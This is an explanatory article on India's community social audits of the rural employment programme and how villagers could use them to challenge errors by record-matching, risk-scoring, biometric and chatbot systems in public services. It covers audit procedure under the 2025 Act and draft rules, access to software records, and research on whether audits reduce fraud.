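# Community Social Audits as Outside Oversight of AI in Public Services

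## What is a community social audit, and what kinds of AI would it examine?

A community social audit is a check of a public programme in which the people it serves compare the official records with their own experience and discuss the results in public. Suppose a 71-year-old widow's state pension stops because software at the pension office has marked her dead. The software compared the list of pensioners with the register of deaths and matched her to a woman in the next village with the same name and nearly the same age. The clerk at the counter can see the word "deceased" on his screen, but not the reason for it. Some weeks later, her village holds a public meeting where someone reads out the name of every local pensioner whose payments stopped because of a recorded death. When the widow stands up at her name, everyone in the room can see that the record is wrong, even if they don't know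 how the software works.

India legally requires such audits in its rural employment programme, which guarantees paid manual work on public projects to village households that ask for it. Parliament replaced the programme's founding law in 2025 but kept the audits. The preamble of the new Act, Parliament of India's *Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (2025), also calls for artificial intelligence in "planning, audits and fraud-risk mitigation". The Act therefore promotes automated systems while keeping a forum where villagers might challenge them.

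### The parts of a social audit

Sowmya Kidambi, who headed the social audit body in Andhra Pradesh and then Telangana for thirteen years, describes how an audit works in BehanBox's *Inside The Radical Promise Of Social Audits Under MGNREGA* (the initials stand for the 2005 employment law). The audit team first gets the records from the implementing agency, which is the department or council that runs the programme. These records are lists of who worked on which days, measurements of the work, sanction orders and payment details. The team goes door to door asking workers whether they worked the days listed and received their full wage, and visits the worksites to check that what was recorded, such as a well, is there. It then presents the mismatches at a public hearing (*jan sunwai* in Hindi), where workers testify and officials have to explain themselves and promise corrections. Afterwards,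 the officials must submit a written "action taken report" on what they corrected, recovered or punished.

In *Social Audits in Service Delivery*, a review of studies from several countries, Pande (2022) sets three requirements for a social audit. Someone must gather and spread information about what people are entitled to, a third party must check practice against that standard, and a public forum must test the findings through testimony. The forum requirement excludes many exercises, including Ghana's Social Audit Clubs, which pass their findings to an anti-corruption organisation without public discussion.

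Social audits also accept an unusual kind of evidence. Kidambi writes that a worker's word that her wage never came counts as evidence in its own right, as does a villager's knowledge that a road exists only on paper. By contrast, the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report of the Task Group on Social Audit* (2010) explains that the national audit office accepts unauthenticated oral evidence only as a supplement, and that it lacks the staff to inspect every rural road. The report praises the hearings for supplying what government auditors could not get themselves, but warns that nobody can generalise from a hearing's findings unless the auditors choose places that represent the whole. That limit may matter more for software than it did for roads, since one bad setting can repeat the same mistake in thousands of villages while each village sees only two or three cases.

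### From wage rolls in Rajasthan to a national statute

Community social audits grew out of a dispute over wages. In the late 1980s, many villagers in dry central Rajasthan lived off government relief works, where pay depended on how much of a set task each labourer completed. Mishra (2003), in *People's Right to Information Movement*, describes one irrigation site where all 140 labourers decided to work diligently and measure the result themselves. The junior engineer agreed that they had done the full task but still offered them 6 rupees a day, when the legal minimum was 11.

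Nikhil Dey is a founding member of the Mazdoor Kisan Shakti Sangathan (MKSS), the Workers' and Farmers' Power Organisation, which formed in 1990 out of struggles over land and wages. In a 2026 interview with the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, he recalled that when workers asked why they were paid less than the minimum wage, they were told that the records showed they had not done enough work, and that the records were secret.

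When MKSS activists did see the records, they found an explanation for the low pay. Officials had padded the wage rolls with the names of people who never worked, and whoever collected the wages for those names profited. Suppose thirty people dig a pond and the roll lists forty. Dividing the engineer's measurement among forty names credits each real digger with only three quarters of what he dug, so honest workers appear to have done less than a full day's task.

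The first public hearing took place on 2 December 1994 in Kot Kirana, after a villager complained of false wage rolls there. A young government officer had already taken the rolls from village to village, found false bills (one was for 7,100 rupees' worth of stone that came from a demolished government building) and reported two officials to the police, who took no action. The hearing publicized the fraud he had found. Before several hundred people, MKSS read out a hundred names from the wage roll, and villagers answered that they had never been to those worksites, that the signatures were forged and that some of the listed workers were dead. The papers also showed a finished revenue office, and people laughed at the bills for its roof, doors and windows because the building had none of them.

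No official came to Kot Kirana to give the other side, and Mishra had worked with MKSS from its beginnings, so his account is an insider's. But Jenkins and Goetz (1999), two academics from British universities, describe the same method in *Accounts and accountability*. A panel of respected people presides, someone reads detailed accounts aloud, and residents testify where their experience differs from the accounts. They argue that only this very local checking can catch the many small diversions of money that a large formal audit misses. These sums can still be significant. In each of the five village councils covered by a January 1998 hearing, at least 100,000 rupees, then about $2,500, was unaccounted for.

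A hearing at Jawaja in January 1995 showed that people can expose some corruption without official records. The village secretaries who kept the papers had refused to hand over copies, so the hearing relied on testimony alone. Five Dalit families (Dalits are the castes once treated as untouchable) said that their village secretary had taken 1,500 rupees from each of their housing grants, and within 48 hours he came to their homes and gave it back. Those families could testify because they knew exactly what they had lost. When a wage roll is padded with the names of dead people, however, their neighbours can't object until somebody reads out the names.

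This led to a long campaign for a right to information, which ended in a national law in 2005. The employment guarantee law of the same year made the audits compulsory. Parliament of India's *Section 17 in The Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act, 2005* (2005) requires the Gram Sabha, the assembly of all registered voters in a village, to monitor the works and conduct regular social audits of every project. The Gram Panchayat, the elected village council, must give it all the relevant documents, including wage rolls, bills and measurement books. The law gave the Gram Sabha this role even though MKSS had held its own meetings partly because the Gram Sabha was, in Mishra's word, "non-functional".

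Activists still distinguish the two kinds of audit by name. In *Auditing by the People*, Dey, Kidambi and Pande (2024) call the movement's own hearings "public audits" and use "social audits" only for the statutory kind, and they want both. Officials often ignored the findings of hearings that had no state backing, and poor people's organisations could not run them on a large scale. The statutory form has spread to thirteen other social programmes, but it lets the state organise its own scrutiny.

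The 2025 Act repeats the duty almost word for word. Section 20, in the official text from the Parliament of India, adds "digital records" and "geo-tagged photographs" to the papers that the council must hand over. It does not mention software, risk scores or decision logs, which are stored records of individual automated decisions, including the inputs, the output and anything a human did in response. Lawyers would need to determine whether "digital records" covers these, and so whether the council must hand them over.

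### Neighbouring practices

Dey often points out that "audit" comes from the Latin for hearing, but most audits today involve little of it. A financial audit checks whether the books balance and the vouchers support them, so well-forged records may pass. In an expert algorithm audit, specialists compare how a system behaves with how it should behave, often without meeting anyone it has assessed. An impact assessment before launch predicts harms from a system's design, when nobody yet has any experience of the system to report. A consultation collects views without checking official claims, which is why Pande's definition excludes Uganda's *baraza* meetings, where residents question local authorities.

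Community social audits differ from the factory inspections that clothing brands also call "social audits", in which private firms, paid by companies in the supply chain, check suppliers against voluntary codes of conduct. Human Rights Watch (2022) concluded that these inspections are not enough to prevent or remedy labour abuses, and Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes Cheating Workers* (2025) accuses the auditing firms of actively undermining workers' rights. A reader who searches for "social audit" will find many such criticisms, but they are not evidence about village hearings.

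Social audits and algorithm audits can overlap. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) sort AI audits by who carries them out: the developer, a contractor the developer pays, or a third party with no such tie. Their third parties include journalists, researchers and "affected communities". Under this scheme, a village hearing about a pension system would be a third-party audit of AI, though an unusual one because it would rely on spoken testimony rather than test data.

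### Wrongful flags, missed cases and four kinds of AI

An automated check can make two kinds of error. A wrongful flag marks an eligible or honest person as ineligible or suspect, as happened to the widow. A missed case is something the system passes but should have caught, such as a pension that a relative keeps collecting after the pensioner dies. The padded wage rolls were, in effect, missed cases under the old paper system.

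In an invented example, a district has 100,000 people on its pension list, and 1,000 of them have died without the office hearing of it. The software finds 950 of the dead, but it also marks as dead 1 per cent of the 99,000 living, which is 990 people. It has judged about 99 per cent of the list correctly, yet more than half of the 1,940 people it reports as dead are alive. Officials could require a closer match before the software marks anyone as dead. That would spare some of the living but miss more of the dead, so somebody has to choose the balance. A village with 300 pensioners would see about three wrongful flags, which would look like clerical errors.

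Public services use at least four kinds of AI that produce such errors, and a citizen would encounter each differently.

**Record matching** decides whether entries on two lists refer to the same person. Because spellings of names vary, villagers round their ages and clerks mistype digits, the software scores how similar two entries are and accepts pairs that score above a cut-off. Some of this software is so simple that it barely counts as AI. An error puts a false fact on a citizen's record, such as that she has died, moved away, or owns a tractor that belongs to someone with the same name. Such facts are easy to disprove in a village because neighbours know who owns the tractor.

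**Risk scoring** uses patterns in past cases to give each claimant a number for how likely fraud or error is, and officials then investigate the people with the highest numbers. An honest claimant may face a home visit, a demand for papers or a frozen payment, and she may never learn that a score prompted it. Hartmann and colleagues mention a welfare-fraud system in Rotterdam that was biased against immigrants. A claimant cannot refute her score by speaking at a meeting, because the score is an estimate of likelihood and proving her honesty does not show that the estimate was unreasonable. Somebody has to compare the scores of many people to show a bias.

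**Face or fingerprint authentication** compares a live scan with a stored one and accepts the person if the two are close enough. The usual wrongful flag is a failed scan, for instance because years of manual work have worn the fingertips smooth. A missed case is an impostor who is accepted. The 2025 Act requires biometric authentication of workers, officials and transactions, so this is the kind of AI India's auditors are most certain to encounter. Dey said in his interview that two million people in Rajasthan had recently lost their pensions because they could not prove through the biometric system that they were alive, but he gave no source for the figure. He also said that before such systems no bureaucrat, however insensitive, would have marked a living person dead. That claim fits a little awkwardly with the handwritten rolls of 1994, which listed dead people as labourers. A person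 whose scan fails knows immediately, and others in the queue may have seen it happen.

**Assistants built on language models** answer questions in ordinary language, using patterns learned from large amounts of text. A department might offer one to the public to explain who qualifies for a benefit, or give one to its clerks to draft letters. Their typical error is a false answer that reads fluently. For example, an assistant might tell a 62-year-old woman that the pension starts at 65, when the rule is 60. If she therefore does not apply, no refusal is recorded, and she has no reason to suspect a mistake. The assistant may answer correctly if she asks again, so the audit will have no record of the error to read aloud unless the department saved the first exchange.

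Dey is hopeful that social audits can also work for algorithms. MKSS has since campaigned with drivers and others who find work through apps, and he says new Indian laws give these workers access to data on their jobs, which they can use to show what the algorithm is doing. Such data can help expose errors that leave a trace in a person's own record, but it helps less with a risk score, where the fault may lie in how the system treats strangers in another district. Pande (2021), in *Social Audits in India*, cautions that even a good social audit may pick up symptoms without finding their causes. A hearing can establish that the widow is alive, but her neighbours cannot tell why the software took her for someone else or how many others it has confused in the same way. The question is which of these errors residents can expose, and what they need from the law to do so.

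## How does a statutory social audit work, step by step?

India's village audits now operate under a new Act but, for now, still follow the old rules. The 2025 Act took effect on 1 July 2026, the date the Ministry of Rural Development (2026) set in a gazette notice that May. Section 20 requires the Gram Sabha to audit all the programme's works in the village, but leaves the method to central government rules. The ministry published a draft of these rules, the *Audit of Scheme Rules 2026* (Ministry of Rural Development, 2026), on 7 August 2026 and allowed thirty days for objections. It did not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

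Schedule I of the new Act, the Government of India's *The Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar And Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (2025), keeps the Ministry of Rural Development's *The Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Audit of Schemes Rules, 2011* (2011) in use until new rules replace them. Nitnaware (2026), in *Centre issues draft rules for VB-GRAMG*, reported that the 2005 employment law would lapse on 1 July together with all its rules, but the audit rules are an exception. Unlike the draft rules, the 2011 rules set no deadline for officials to answer a village's findings, which matters to anyone who testifies today.

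Suppose a village holds an audit under the draft rules and schedules its meeting for 1 March 2027. Kamla, a labourer there, lost her household's work card the previous autumn because software flagged it as a duplicate of a card belonging to another woman with the same name. A household needs this card to ask for guaranteed work. The Act lets officials cancel a card on only three grounds: it is a duplicate, the whole household has left for good, or all its adults have died. Record-matching software could get any of these wrong.

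### Before the village meets

The social audit unit is the state body that trains auditors and organises audits. At the start of the year, it schedules at least one audit every six months for each Gram Panchayat. It sends the schedule to the District Programme Coordinator, who is responsible for running the employment programme in the district and is normally also the head of the district administration.

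Next, the Programme Officer, who runs the programme in a block (a group of village councils), must collect records from all the implementing agencies and give copies to the unit at least fifteen days before the meeting, which means by 14 February in Kamla's village. Another clause of the draft sets the deadline fifteen days before the start of the audit, which would be earlier because the checking comes before the meeting. The public should get the records at the same time, as cheap photocopies and, under the draft, as searchable and machine-readable files online. The online files are new and could help people find software errors. For example, a student in the state capital could count the cards that officials cancelled as duplicates in five hundred villages, which nobody at a village meeting can do.

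The unit then sends a team of trained local people, none of whom may live in the council area they audit. At least a quarter of the village auditors must come from Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe households, groups that Indian law recognises as historically disadvantaged, and the unit must pay them no less than the programme's rate for skilled labour. Together with the labourers themselves, the team makes five checks:

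- It asks the people on the muster rolls (the attendance and wage lists) whether the entries and payments are right.
- It visits the worksites to compare the quantity of work with the records and to judge its quality.
- It goes through the cash book and bank statements.
- It examines the bills for materials, including whether the agency bought them economically and by the proper procedure.
- It looks at any other payment from the programme's funds.

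Each of these checks begins with a payment or a piece of work, and Kamla has neither. Without a card she got no work, so she is on no muster roll and no auditor has a reason to visit her. The team would find her only if someone searched the card register for cancellations or if she came forward herself. The method developed to catch names that should not be on a list, and it is weaker at finding people who were wrongly left off.

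Biometric attendance raises a similar problem. Schedule I requires a daily biometric record at each worksite and daily public display of the attendance details. If the scanner rejects a labourer's worn fingerprint, the roll may show her as absent even though she dug alongside twenty neighbours that day. Her neighbours can say at the meeting that she was there, if someone has compared the roll with everyone who was at the worksite, not just the people it lists.

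### At the meeting

The audit meeting is a special session of the Gram Sabha. It opens with the action taken report from the previous audit, so villagers hear what officials did about the last findings before they discuss the new ones. The team then presents its results, and anyone with relevant information may speak. The meeting must consider both whether the money was properly spent and whether labourers received what the Act guarantees them, so Kamla's complaint belongs there even though no money is missing.

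All elected members of the councils and all staff who implement the programme must attend and answer questions. The 2011 rules expressly included staff of non-governmental organisations, self-help groups and the agencies that pay out wages, but the draft drops those words. Neither text mentions the people who build or run software. The block official can confirm that the computer marked Kamla's card as a duplicate, but perhaps nobody in the room can explain why.

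The District Programme Coordinator, who is responsible for the programme being audited, attends as an "observer" or sends an official instead. The observer's job is to keep the proceedings smooth, fair and transparent.

There may also be an ombudsperson, an official whom the state appoints in each district to investigate complaints and issue awards. The ministry's November 2026 guidelines require ombudspersons to attend at least three social audit hearings or Gram Sabhas every month, according to Business Standard's *Centre issues grievance redressal guidelines for VB-G RAM G scheme* (2026). This is firmer than an older Government of Tripura notice, which asked for attendance only "as far as practicable", but the number is still small. If a district had 300 village councils and held 600 audits a year, an ombudsperson who did the minimum would attend 36 meetings, covering at most 6% of the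 audits.

Kamla doesn't have to wait for the audit. The ombudsperson hears complaints about work cards and the denial of legal entitlements. The ministry has also issued final rules on grievances. IANS's *Govt notifies grievance redressal rules for rural employment scheme* (2026) describes a system of complaint officers at village, block and district level, with fifteen days to resolve a case. That would probably suit her better than an audit that can take seven months to close. But a complaint officer sees one cancelled card, whereas if three other women report the same problem at the audit meeting, the village has evidence that the fault lies in the software or its settings and that other villages should look for it too.

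### From the findings to closure

The draft's main addition to the 2011 rules is a timetable for what happens after the meeting.

| Step | Limit in the 2026 draft | Latest date after a meeting on 1 March 2027 | 2011 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit uploads the findings and minutes | 7 days after the meeting | 8 March | No limit |
| Unit sends final findings to the Programme Officer | 21 days after the meeting | 22 March | No limit |
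| Programme Officer submits the action taken report | 30 days after receiving the findings | 21 April | No limit |
| District Programme Coordinator submits it, if the Programme Officer has not | 30 more days | 21 May | No such step |
| Block-level public hearing discusses the report | 30 days after the unit receives it | 20 June | No such step |
| State recovers misappropriated money | 5 months after the meeting | 1 August | No limit |
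| Unit completes the whole process | 7 months after the meeting | 1 October | No limit |

After the upload, the observer, the elected members and the programme staff who attended have seven days to point out errors. The draft does not give this chance to the people who testified. If the minutes garble Kamla's statement, the official she blamed can ask for a correction, but she has no formal way to do so. If nobody objects, the portal automatically forwards the report to the Programme Officer ten days after the upload.

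The Programme Officer must then correct the fault, punish anyone responsible where that applies, and record these steps in the action taken report. If he misses the thirty-day deadline, the portal refers the matter to the District Programme Coordinator. Both officials run the programme, so the people being audited report on their own corrections. As a safeguard, a public hearing must be held in the block at least once a month to review whether their replies are adequate. The unit may close a case only after the hearing has discussed the reply, and only if the unit finds the reply satisfactory.

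The draft requires closure within seven months "in all cases", but the unit may close a case only when it is satisfied. If officials restore Kamla's card but never explain the mistake, or reply that the computer was right, the unit should presumably refuse to close the case. The draft then tells it to take "further necessary action" but gives it no power to compel a better answer, so an overworked unit with a deadline on a public dashboard may accept a poor one.

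The next audit would also fall due around 1 September, a month before the final deadline for the cases from March, so villagers would at least hear then how far those cases had got. Even if officials used all the time allowed, the stages up to the block hearing and the unit's decision would take 126 days, so the longer limit leaves about three months to spare.

The rules on stolen money are stricter about enforcement but looser about repaying workers. The state must recover the money within five months, and Schedule I requires the District Programme Coordinator, after taking legal advice, to have a police case opened where an audit report contains evidence of financial irregularity. The 2011 rules required officials to pay stolen wages to the workers within seven days of recovering them. The draft omits this requirement and instead explains how to return the central and state governments'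 shares to each of them. Workers still have a right to their wages under the Act.

### Who controls the audit unit

The draft gives each state's unit a governing body, chaired by the state's Principal Accountant General (Audit), an officer of the national audit office. The other members are the top civil servant of the rural development or village councils department, the unit's director, and five people from civil society, academic or training organisations with long experience of transparency work, at least two of them women. The department's top civil servant can be a member but not the chair, a restriction the draft presents as a safeguard for independence.

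An older answer to a question in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, describes a body with five outside members whom the state government selected. The draft does not specify who chooses them now, but it lets the central government decide how a unit's director is appointed and for how long. The central government also pays for the audits, up to 1 per cent of the programme's total spending. Much of a unit's freedom will depend on how governments use these powers.

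### What the 2005 law and Meghalaya did differently

Most of this procedure is older than the 2025 Act. *The Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act, 2005* (Government of India, 2005) gave the Gram Sabha much the same duty, and the 2011 rules already included the six-monthly cycle, the fifteen-day handover, the outside auditors and a ban on interference by the implementing agency. The 2025 Act raised the maximum penalty for breaking any of its provisions from 1,000 rupees to 10,000. A council secretary who refuses to hand over the wage rolls could be fined more than before, but the maximum is still small compared with the 100,000 rupees or more that went unaccounted for in each of five councils in 1998.

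The new Act's Schedule I also drops the monthly social audit. The old law's Schedule I required a "concurrent" social audit of all works every month in addition to the six-monthly one, according to *Social audit and accountability*, a page on the government-backed information site Vikaspedia. The new schedule's paragraph on concurrent evaluation instead calls for technology-enabled monitoring, with verified data systems, spatial technologies and weekly public disclosures. Software seems to be taking over some of the frequent checking that the old law assigned to people, which makes public scrutiny of that software more important.

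Meghalaya, a small state in north-eastern India, extended social audits beyond employment. *Institutionalising Social Audit in Meghalaya* (2018) describes the state's 2017 Act as the first state law explicitly meant to make audits by public hearing a regular institution, in towns as well as villages. Section 4 of the Government of Meghalaya's *Meghalaya Community Participation and Public Services Social Audit Act, 2017* (2017) makes audits compulsory for every programme on an attached list, which the state can revise by official notice. The Better India reported that officials tried the law on 26 schemes in 18 villages and then applied it to 21 schemes across 11 departments. The Government of Meghalaya's *Meghalaya Community Participation and Public Services Social Audit (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2024) extended audits to schemes outside the list whenever the state's programme evaluation department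 names them in an official notice.

This breadth could help with AI because several programmes may rely on the same software. Suppose a state checks its pensions, food rations and work cards against one register of deaths. An audit of the employment programme alone would find a few cancelled cards. Auditors with authority over all three programmes might find that the same living people had lost their pensions, rations and work cards at once, which would suggest that the register or the matching software was the cause.

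### Can the village see the AI's records?

Schedule I of the 2025 Act repeats the preamble's call for artificial intelligence in planning, audits and fraud prevention, and includes it in the core objectives of the schemes that states must set up. None of the Act's 37 sections specifies which decisions software may make. Section 24, on technology, covers biometric authentication, satellite mapping, monitoring apps and "strengthening of the social audit mechanism", but does not require anyone to explain an automated decision.

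On 28 June 2026 the ministry launched an AI-enabled portal for its internal audits, according to IANS's *Govt launches AI-enabled rural internal audit portal to strengthen transparency* (2026). The portal handles compliance audits and "risk-based" audits, which focus on the places where trouble seems most likely. It belongs to the ministry's accountants and is not used in the village hearings.

The draft rules' list of records for the auditors repeats the 2011 list almost word for word, apart from the new name of the work card. It includes the registers of cards, employment, works, assets and complaints, along with sanctions, estimates, muster rolls, wage payments, bills and measurement books. Although section 20(3) refers to "digital records", the list includes no fraud flags, matching rules, score cut-offs or model versions (the labels that show which edition of the software made a decision).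 Kamla's village can count on seeing the card register, perhaps with "duplicate" beside her name, but not which other card the software compared with hers or how close a match it required.

A lawyer for the village would start with the catch-all at the end of that list, "any other documents that the Social Audit Unit requires", which most naturally means that the unit decides what it needs. The named papers look like examples, because the list begins with "such as" and section 20(3) covers "all records and documents required for conduct of the social audit". Schedule I also makes the Act's guarantees subject to social audit, along with its works and spending. If Kamla lost her guaranteed work because of software, the auditors can hardly review that guarantee without knowing the reasons for the software's output. The lawyer could add that Parliament put "digital records" into the same Act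 that promotes AI, and must have meant more than scanned wage rolls. Another paragraph of Schedule I opens all accounts and records "relating to the scheme" to free public scrutiny and promises copies within three working days.

The department's lawyer would reply that every item on the list concerns cards, works, wages, materials or complaints. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind, and the general phrase in section 20(3) is "all other connected books of account and papers". The section says these may be physical or electronic, but the format doesn't change the kind of record it covers. The ministry also copied the 2011 list into its draft even though Parliament had by then made AI an aim of the programme. The lawyer could also question who has to hand over records. Section 20(3) binds the Gram Panchayat, which is unlikely to hold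 the logs of a state or national computer system. The draft also covers the records of all implementing agencies, but the Act defines these as public bodies that carry out works. A department that only runs a database might deny that it is an implementing agency, and the Act doesn't list private software companies. Finally, the right to see documents covers only documents that exist, and nothing in the draft obliges an agency to keep a log of its software's decisions.

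The village probably has the better case for seeing Kamla's own file. Cancelling a card is an official act that the law permits on three grounds, and an audit of her guarantee makes little sense if nobody can see the basis for the ground officials used. The village's case is weaker for the software's general rules and versions, which are less like anything on the list and which a contractor may hold.

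The draft also creates a practical obstacle to the wider reading, because anything auditors receive under the list must be published online at the same time, in downloadable form. Muster rolls are released so that the public can see them, but publishing fraud flags would name honest people under suspicion, and publishing the exact cut-offs might help dishonest people stay just below them. Officials could cite both risks as reasons to hand over nothing, and the draft has no provision for showing sensitive records to trained auditors without posting them online.

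Another part of the draft may allow a more direct check on the software. It lets the Comptroller and Auditor General, the head of the national audit office, decide the scope of his own audits of the programme, and expressly includes "information technology audit", a phrase absent from the 2011 rules. Each state must also send him a yearly summary of its social audit findings. If enough villages reported cards like Kamla's, and the state's summary kept that detail, his staff would have grounds to examine the matching system. The draft does not require them to report their findings to the village.

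## Do social audits improve public services?

A social audit can find a fault, get it corrected and deter officials from repeating it, but success at one of these does not guarantee the others. Suppose Kamla's village establishes that software wrongly cancelled her work card. Officials still have to restore the card, and the audit deters new faults only if they take more care over other people's cards because they expect another audit. India's audits have found many faults, but officials seem to have corrected only a minority of them, and the evidence on deterrence is mixed. Much of the research is about South Asia. Of the 28 works that Pande reviewed in 2022, 17 concern India, Bangladesh or Nepal.

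### Finding faults

The most detailed figures come from Andhra Pradesh, the first Indian state to make the audits routine. Afridi and Iversen (2014), in *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery*, collected the original reports of 711 audits held there between 2006 and 2010. Their sample started with 300 village councils, three in each of 100 randomly chosen blocks. The average audit recorded almost six complaints upheld at the public hearing. About 87 per cent concerned labour, such as late wages or pay drawn in the names of people who hadn't worked. Most of the rest concerned materials and involved more money, averaging 28,786 rupees each, compared with 10,289 for a labour complaint.

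Residents and trained auditors found different kinds of problems. In the first round, residents filed 80 per cent of the labour complaints, while the audit teams filed 80 per cent of the materials complaints. Residents improved with practice, and by the third round 60 per cent of their materials complaints concerned faults that Afridi and Iversen class as hard to detect, such as bribes or missing expenditure records.

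In one Andhra Pradesh district, most complaints reached the auditors before any meeting took place. For *Spectators or Participants?*, Yamini Aiyar and Soumya Kapoor Mehta surveyed 206 labourers in eight of the district's villages in 2012. They found that 83 per cent knew about the door-to-door checks, half knew about the village meeting, and 19 per cent knew about the hearing for the whole block. Of the 141 who knew of the audit and had a complaint, 125 raised it, but only 22 spoke at the village meeting and 14 at the block hearing. Without the home visits, the audit would probably have missed most of these complaints.

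### Correcting them

Of those 125 people, 112 said that their complaint was still unresolved. The survey deliberately included many complainants. Officials may also have settled some cases without the complainants knowing, since nobody had a duty to tell them the outcome. But the state's own figures also show slow progress. Aiyar and Mehta report that over six rounds of audits, the state recovered 230 million of the 1.41 billion rupees that auditors had found missing, or about 16 per cent. It dismissed 5,220 of the 49,194 officials implicated and suspended another 1,230.

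Afridi and Iversen counted faults instead of officials, using state data for eight districts up to October 2013. Of 107,387 faults, fewer than 1 per cent had led to a dismissal or criminal action. About 87 per cent of the 722 million rupees involved was still outstanding. The counts of faults and officials are compatible, since one dismissed official may have been responsible for dozens of faults.

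These figures are old, come from a state that took the audits unusually seriously, and predate the deadlines in the 2026 draft rules. *Essays on Incentives and Design in Public Institutions* (Wong, 2021) reports that Jharkhand, which started systematic audits in 2016, had recovered about 110 million rupees ($1.5 million), or around 0.8 per cent of a single year's spending on the programme. Andhra Pradesh's audits cost between 0.5 and 1 per cent of programme spending every year, so recovered money is unlikely to cover the cost of a state's audits. The case for audits has to rest on deterrence and on corrections that recovery totals leave out, such as restoring a work card.

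Officials gave Aiyar and Mehta different reasons for correcting so little. Some refused to accept the findings because, they said, the village auditors were "illiterate" or lacked technical skills. This resistance weakened with time, as lower-level officials accepted 55 per cent of findings in the first round and 85 per cent in the third. Others said they had too much work, and for many the employment programme was an addition to their main job.

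Social audits are also based on the assumption that hearing from the people affected will move officials to act. Kruks-Wisner and Kumar (2026), in *Democratizing Bureaucracy*, tested a version of this idea on 1,293 officials in 258 of Jharkhand's 264 block offices. Each official watched a video in which either residents described a water or housing problem or a narrator presented government statistics about it. Officials who saw the residents felt sadder and angrier and were 11.5 percentage points more likely to ask a follow-up question, but they were no more willing to act.

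The officials then heard a story about how residents had pursued the problem. In one version the residents signed a petition and sent a delegation to the block office, and in the other they circulated a video on WhatsApp. The video made officials feel more pressure to respond, mainly because they feared their superiors would be angry. It also raised their stated willingness to act, but only slightly (by 0.1 standard deviations, p = 0.06).

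The study asked officials hypothetical questions rather than testing public hearings. Whichever video they had seen, 99 per cent of them said they would do something, so testimony could make little difference to their answers. Still, the study suggests that the widow who speaks at her village meeting is more likely to get results if someone senior to the pension clerk is present or will hear about it afterwards.

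### Deterring new ones

If audits deter cheating, a second or third audit of the same place should find less of it. Afridi and Iversen compared later rounds with the first in the same blocks, allowing for trends across the state and within each district. The number of labour complaints did not change significantly. The money involved per labour complaint fell between the second and third rounds, but the fall was only marginally significant. Materials complaints rose from an average of 0.4 per audit in the first round to 1.1 in the third. After adjusting for the state and district trends, they estimated the increase at 324 per cent.

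Researchers conclude that cheating moved to where residents see less of it. A labourer knows how many days she worked and what she was paid, and she loses money if the wage roll is wrong. But if the bill for a culvert lists sixty bags of cement and the builder used only forty, no villager personally loses money, and the evidence is inside the concrete. An official who expects villagers to check the wage roll can pad the cement bill instead.

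The increase could also mean that people got better at spotting materials fraud. Afridi and Iversen account for improvements that happened everywhere in the same year, but not for what auditors and villagers learned from one more audit in their own block. They also repeated the analysis using only the auditors' own complaints, in case officials had frightened villagers into silence, and missing expenditure records still increased. Projects that existed only on paper also increased in the second round, which fits their explanation badly because any villager can expose such a project by walking to the site.

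An experiment in Indonesia measured missing money directly. For *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007), engineers independently estimated what more than 600 village road projects should have cost, and Olken compared their estimates with what the villages reported spending. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4 per cent to 100 per cent in some villages reduced missing spending from 27.7 to 19.2 per cent, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*. Getting more villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average, although it reduced missing wages, but not missing materials, according to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*.

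Olken found the same divide between wages and materials in another country, with a better measure. Afridi and Iversen also cite a later paper of his in which villagers' perception of corruption in the road programme rose by only 0.8 per cent when actual corruption rose by 10 per cent. His experiment tested outside auditors and village participation separately, whereas an Indian social audit sends trained auditors to help villagers check the records, so it goes too far to read the experiment as a verdict against social audits, as is sometimes done. An average across all villages may also hide a larger effect of participation where no government audit was coming, because people who expect auditors may leave the checking to them.

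Social audits in Jharkhand do combine the two. The state gave 4,180 village councils their first audit between 2016 and 2019, in random order, and no council could be audited again until all had been audited once. The longer a council waited, the more certain its officials could be that they were next. Wong could therefore compare how officials spent the programme's money when they thought an audit was unlikely, fairly likely or almost certain.

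Total spending fell only when officials were almost certain of an audit. It fell by 15 per cent, mostly in wages. Wong reports in *Jharkhand MNREGA audits can revolutionise corruption deterrence* that officials who thought an audit fairly likely spent 24 per cent more on materials. Auditors also found more materials fraud from that period. Spending also shifted after an audit began. Wage spending fell by 17 per cent in the month of the audit and the month after it, and materials spending then rose by 24 to 30 per cent over the next few months.

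Together with the Indonesian results, this makes it fairly likely that the shift in Andhra Pradesh was real and not just better detection. But spending is an indirect measure of theft. Lower wage spending could mean that officials are stealing less or that they are offering people less work. Wong's checks suggest less theft, but a trial in Bihar shows why the possibility of less work also needs attention.

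### Less fraud and less work in Bihar

Charity Troyer Moore and Rohini Pande (not the Pande of the 2022 review) ran the Bihar trial with colleagues and the state's social audit unit. In the 2019–20 financial year, the state planned many more audits than before, but not enough to reach every village council. The trial's analysis plan, *Do At-Scale Social Audits Improve Service Delivery* (2021), describes how the researchers randomly chose which of 3,437 councils would get an audit. They assigned audits to 2,178 councils, but the auditors, mostly women from village self-help groups, reached only 873 of them (40 per cent). The auditors also audited 26 of the 1,259 councils in the comparison group. Comparing the two groups as assigned will therefore understate the effect of an actual audit.

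The first results, from official records, showed that the number of days of work recorded under the programme fell when the audits began and stayed lower for months. Officials may have stopped listing people who never worked, which is the purpose of an audit. They may also have opened fewer worksites, or villagers who heard about the corruption may have stopped asking for work. Official records cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because a false day of work looks the same in them as a real one. Moore (2021) therefore planned, in the trial's registration, a survey in 274 of the councils to ask people on the wage rolls whether they had worked and to find others who had worked without being listed.

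Survey data on whether social audits improve public services are mixed. *Accountability at a Cost?* (Moore, Pande and a co-author, 2024) reports in its abstract that audits reduced corruption in the public works programme, where the main fraud was listing people who had not worked. But the share of residents who took part in the programme also fell by more than half in audited communities, though those who still got work received as much as before. The same audits had much better results in a housing scheme that pays families to build their own homes. Kickbacks to local leaders fell by 28 per cent, and families kept 7 per cent more income.

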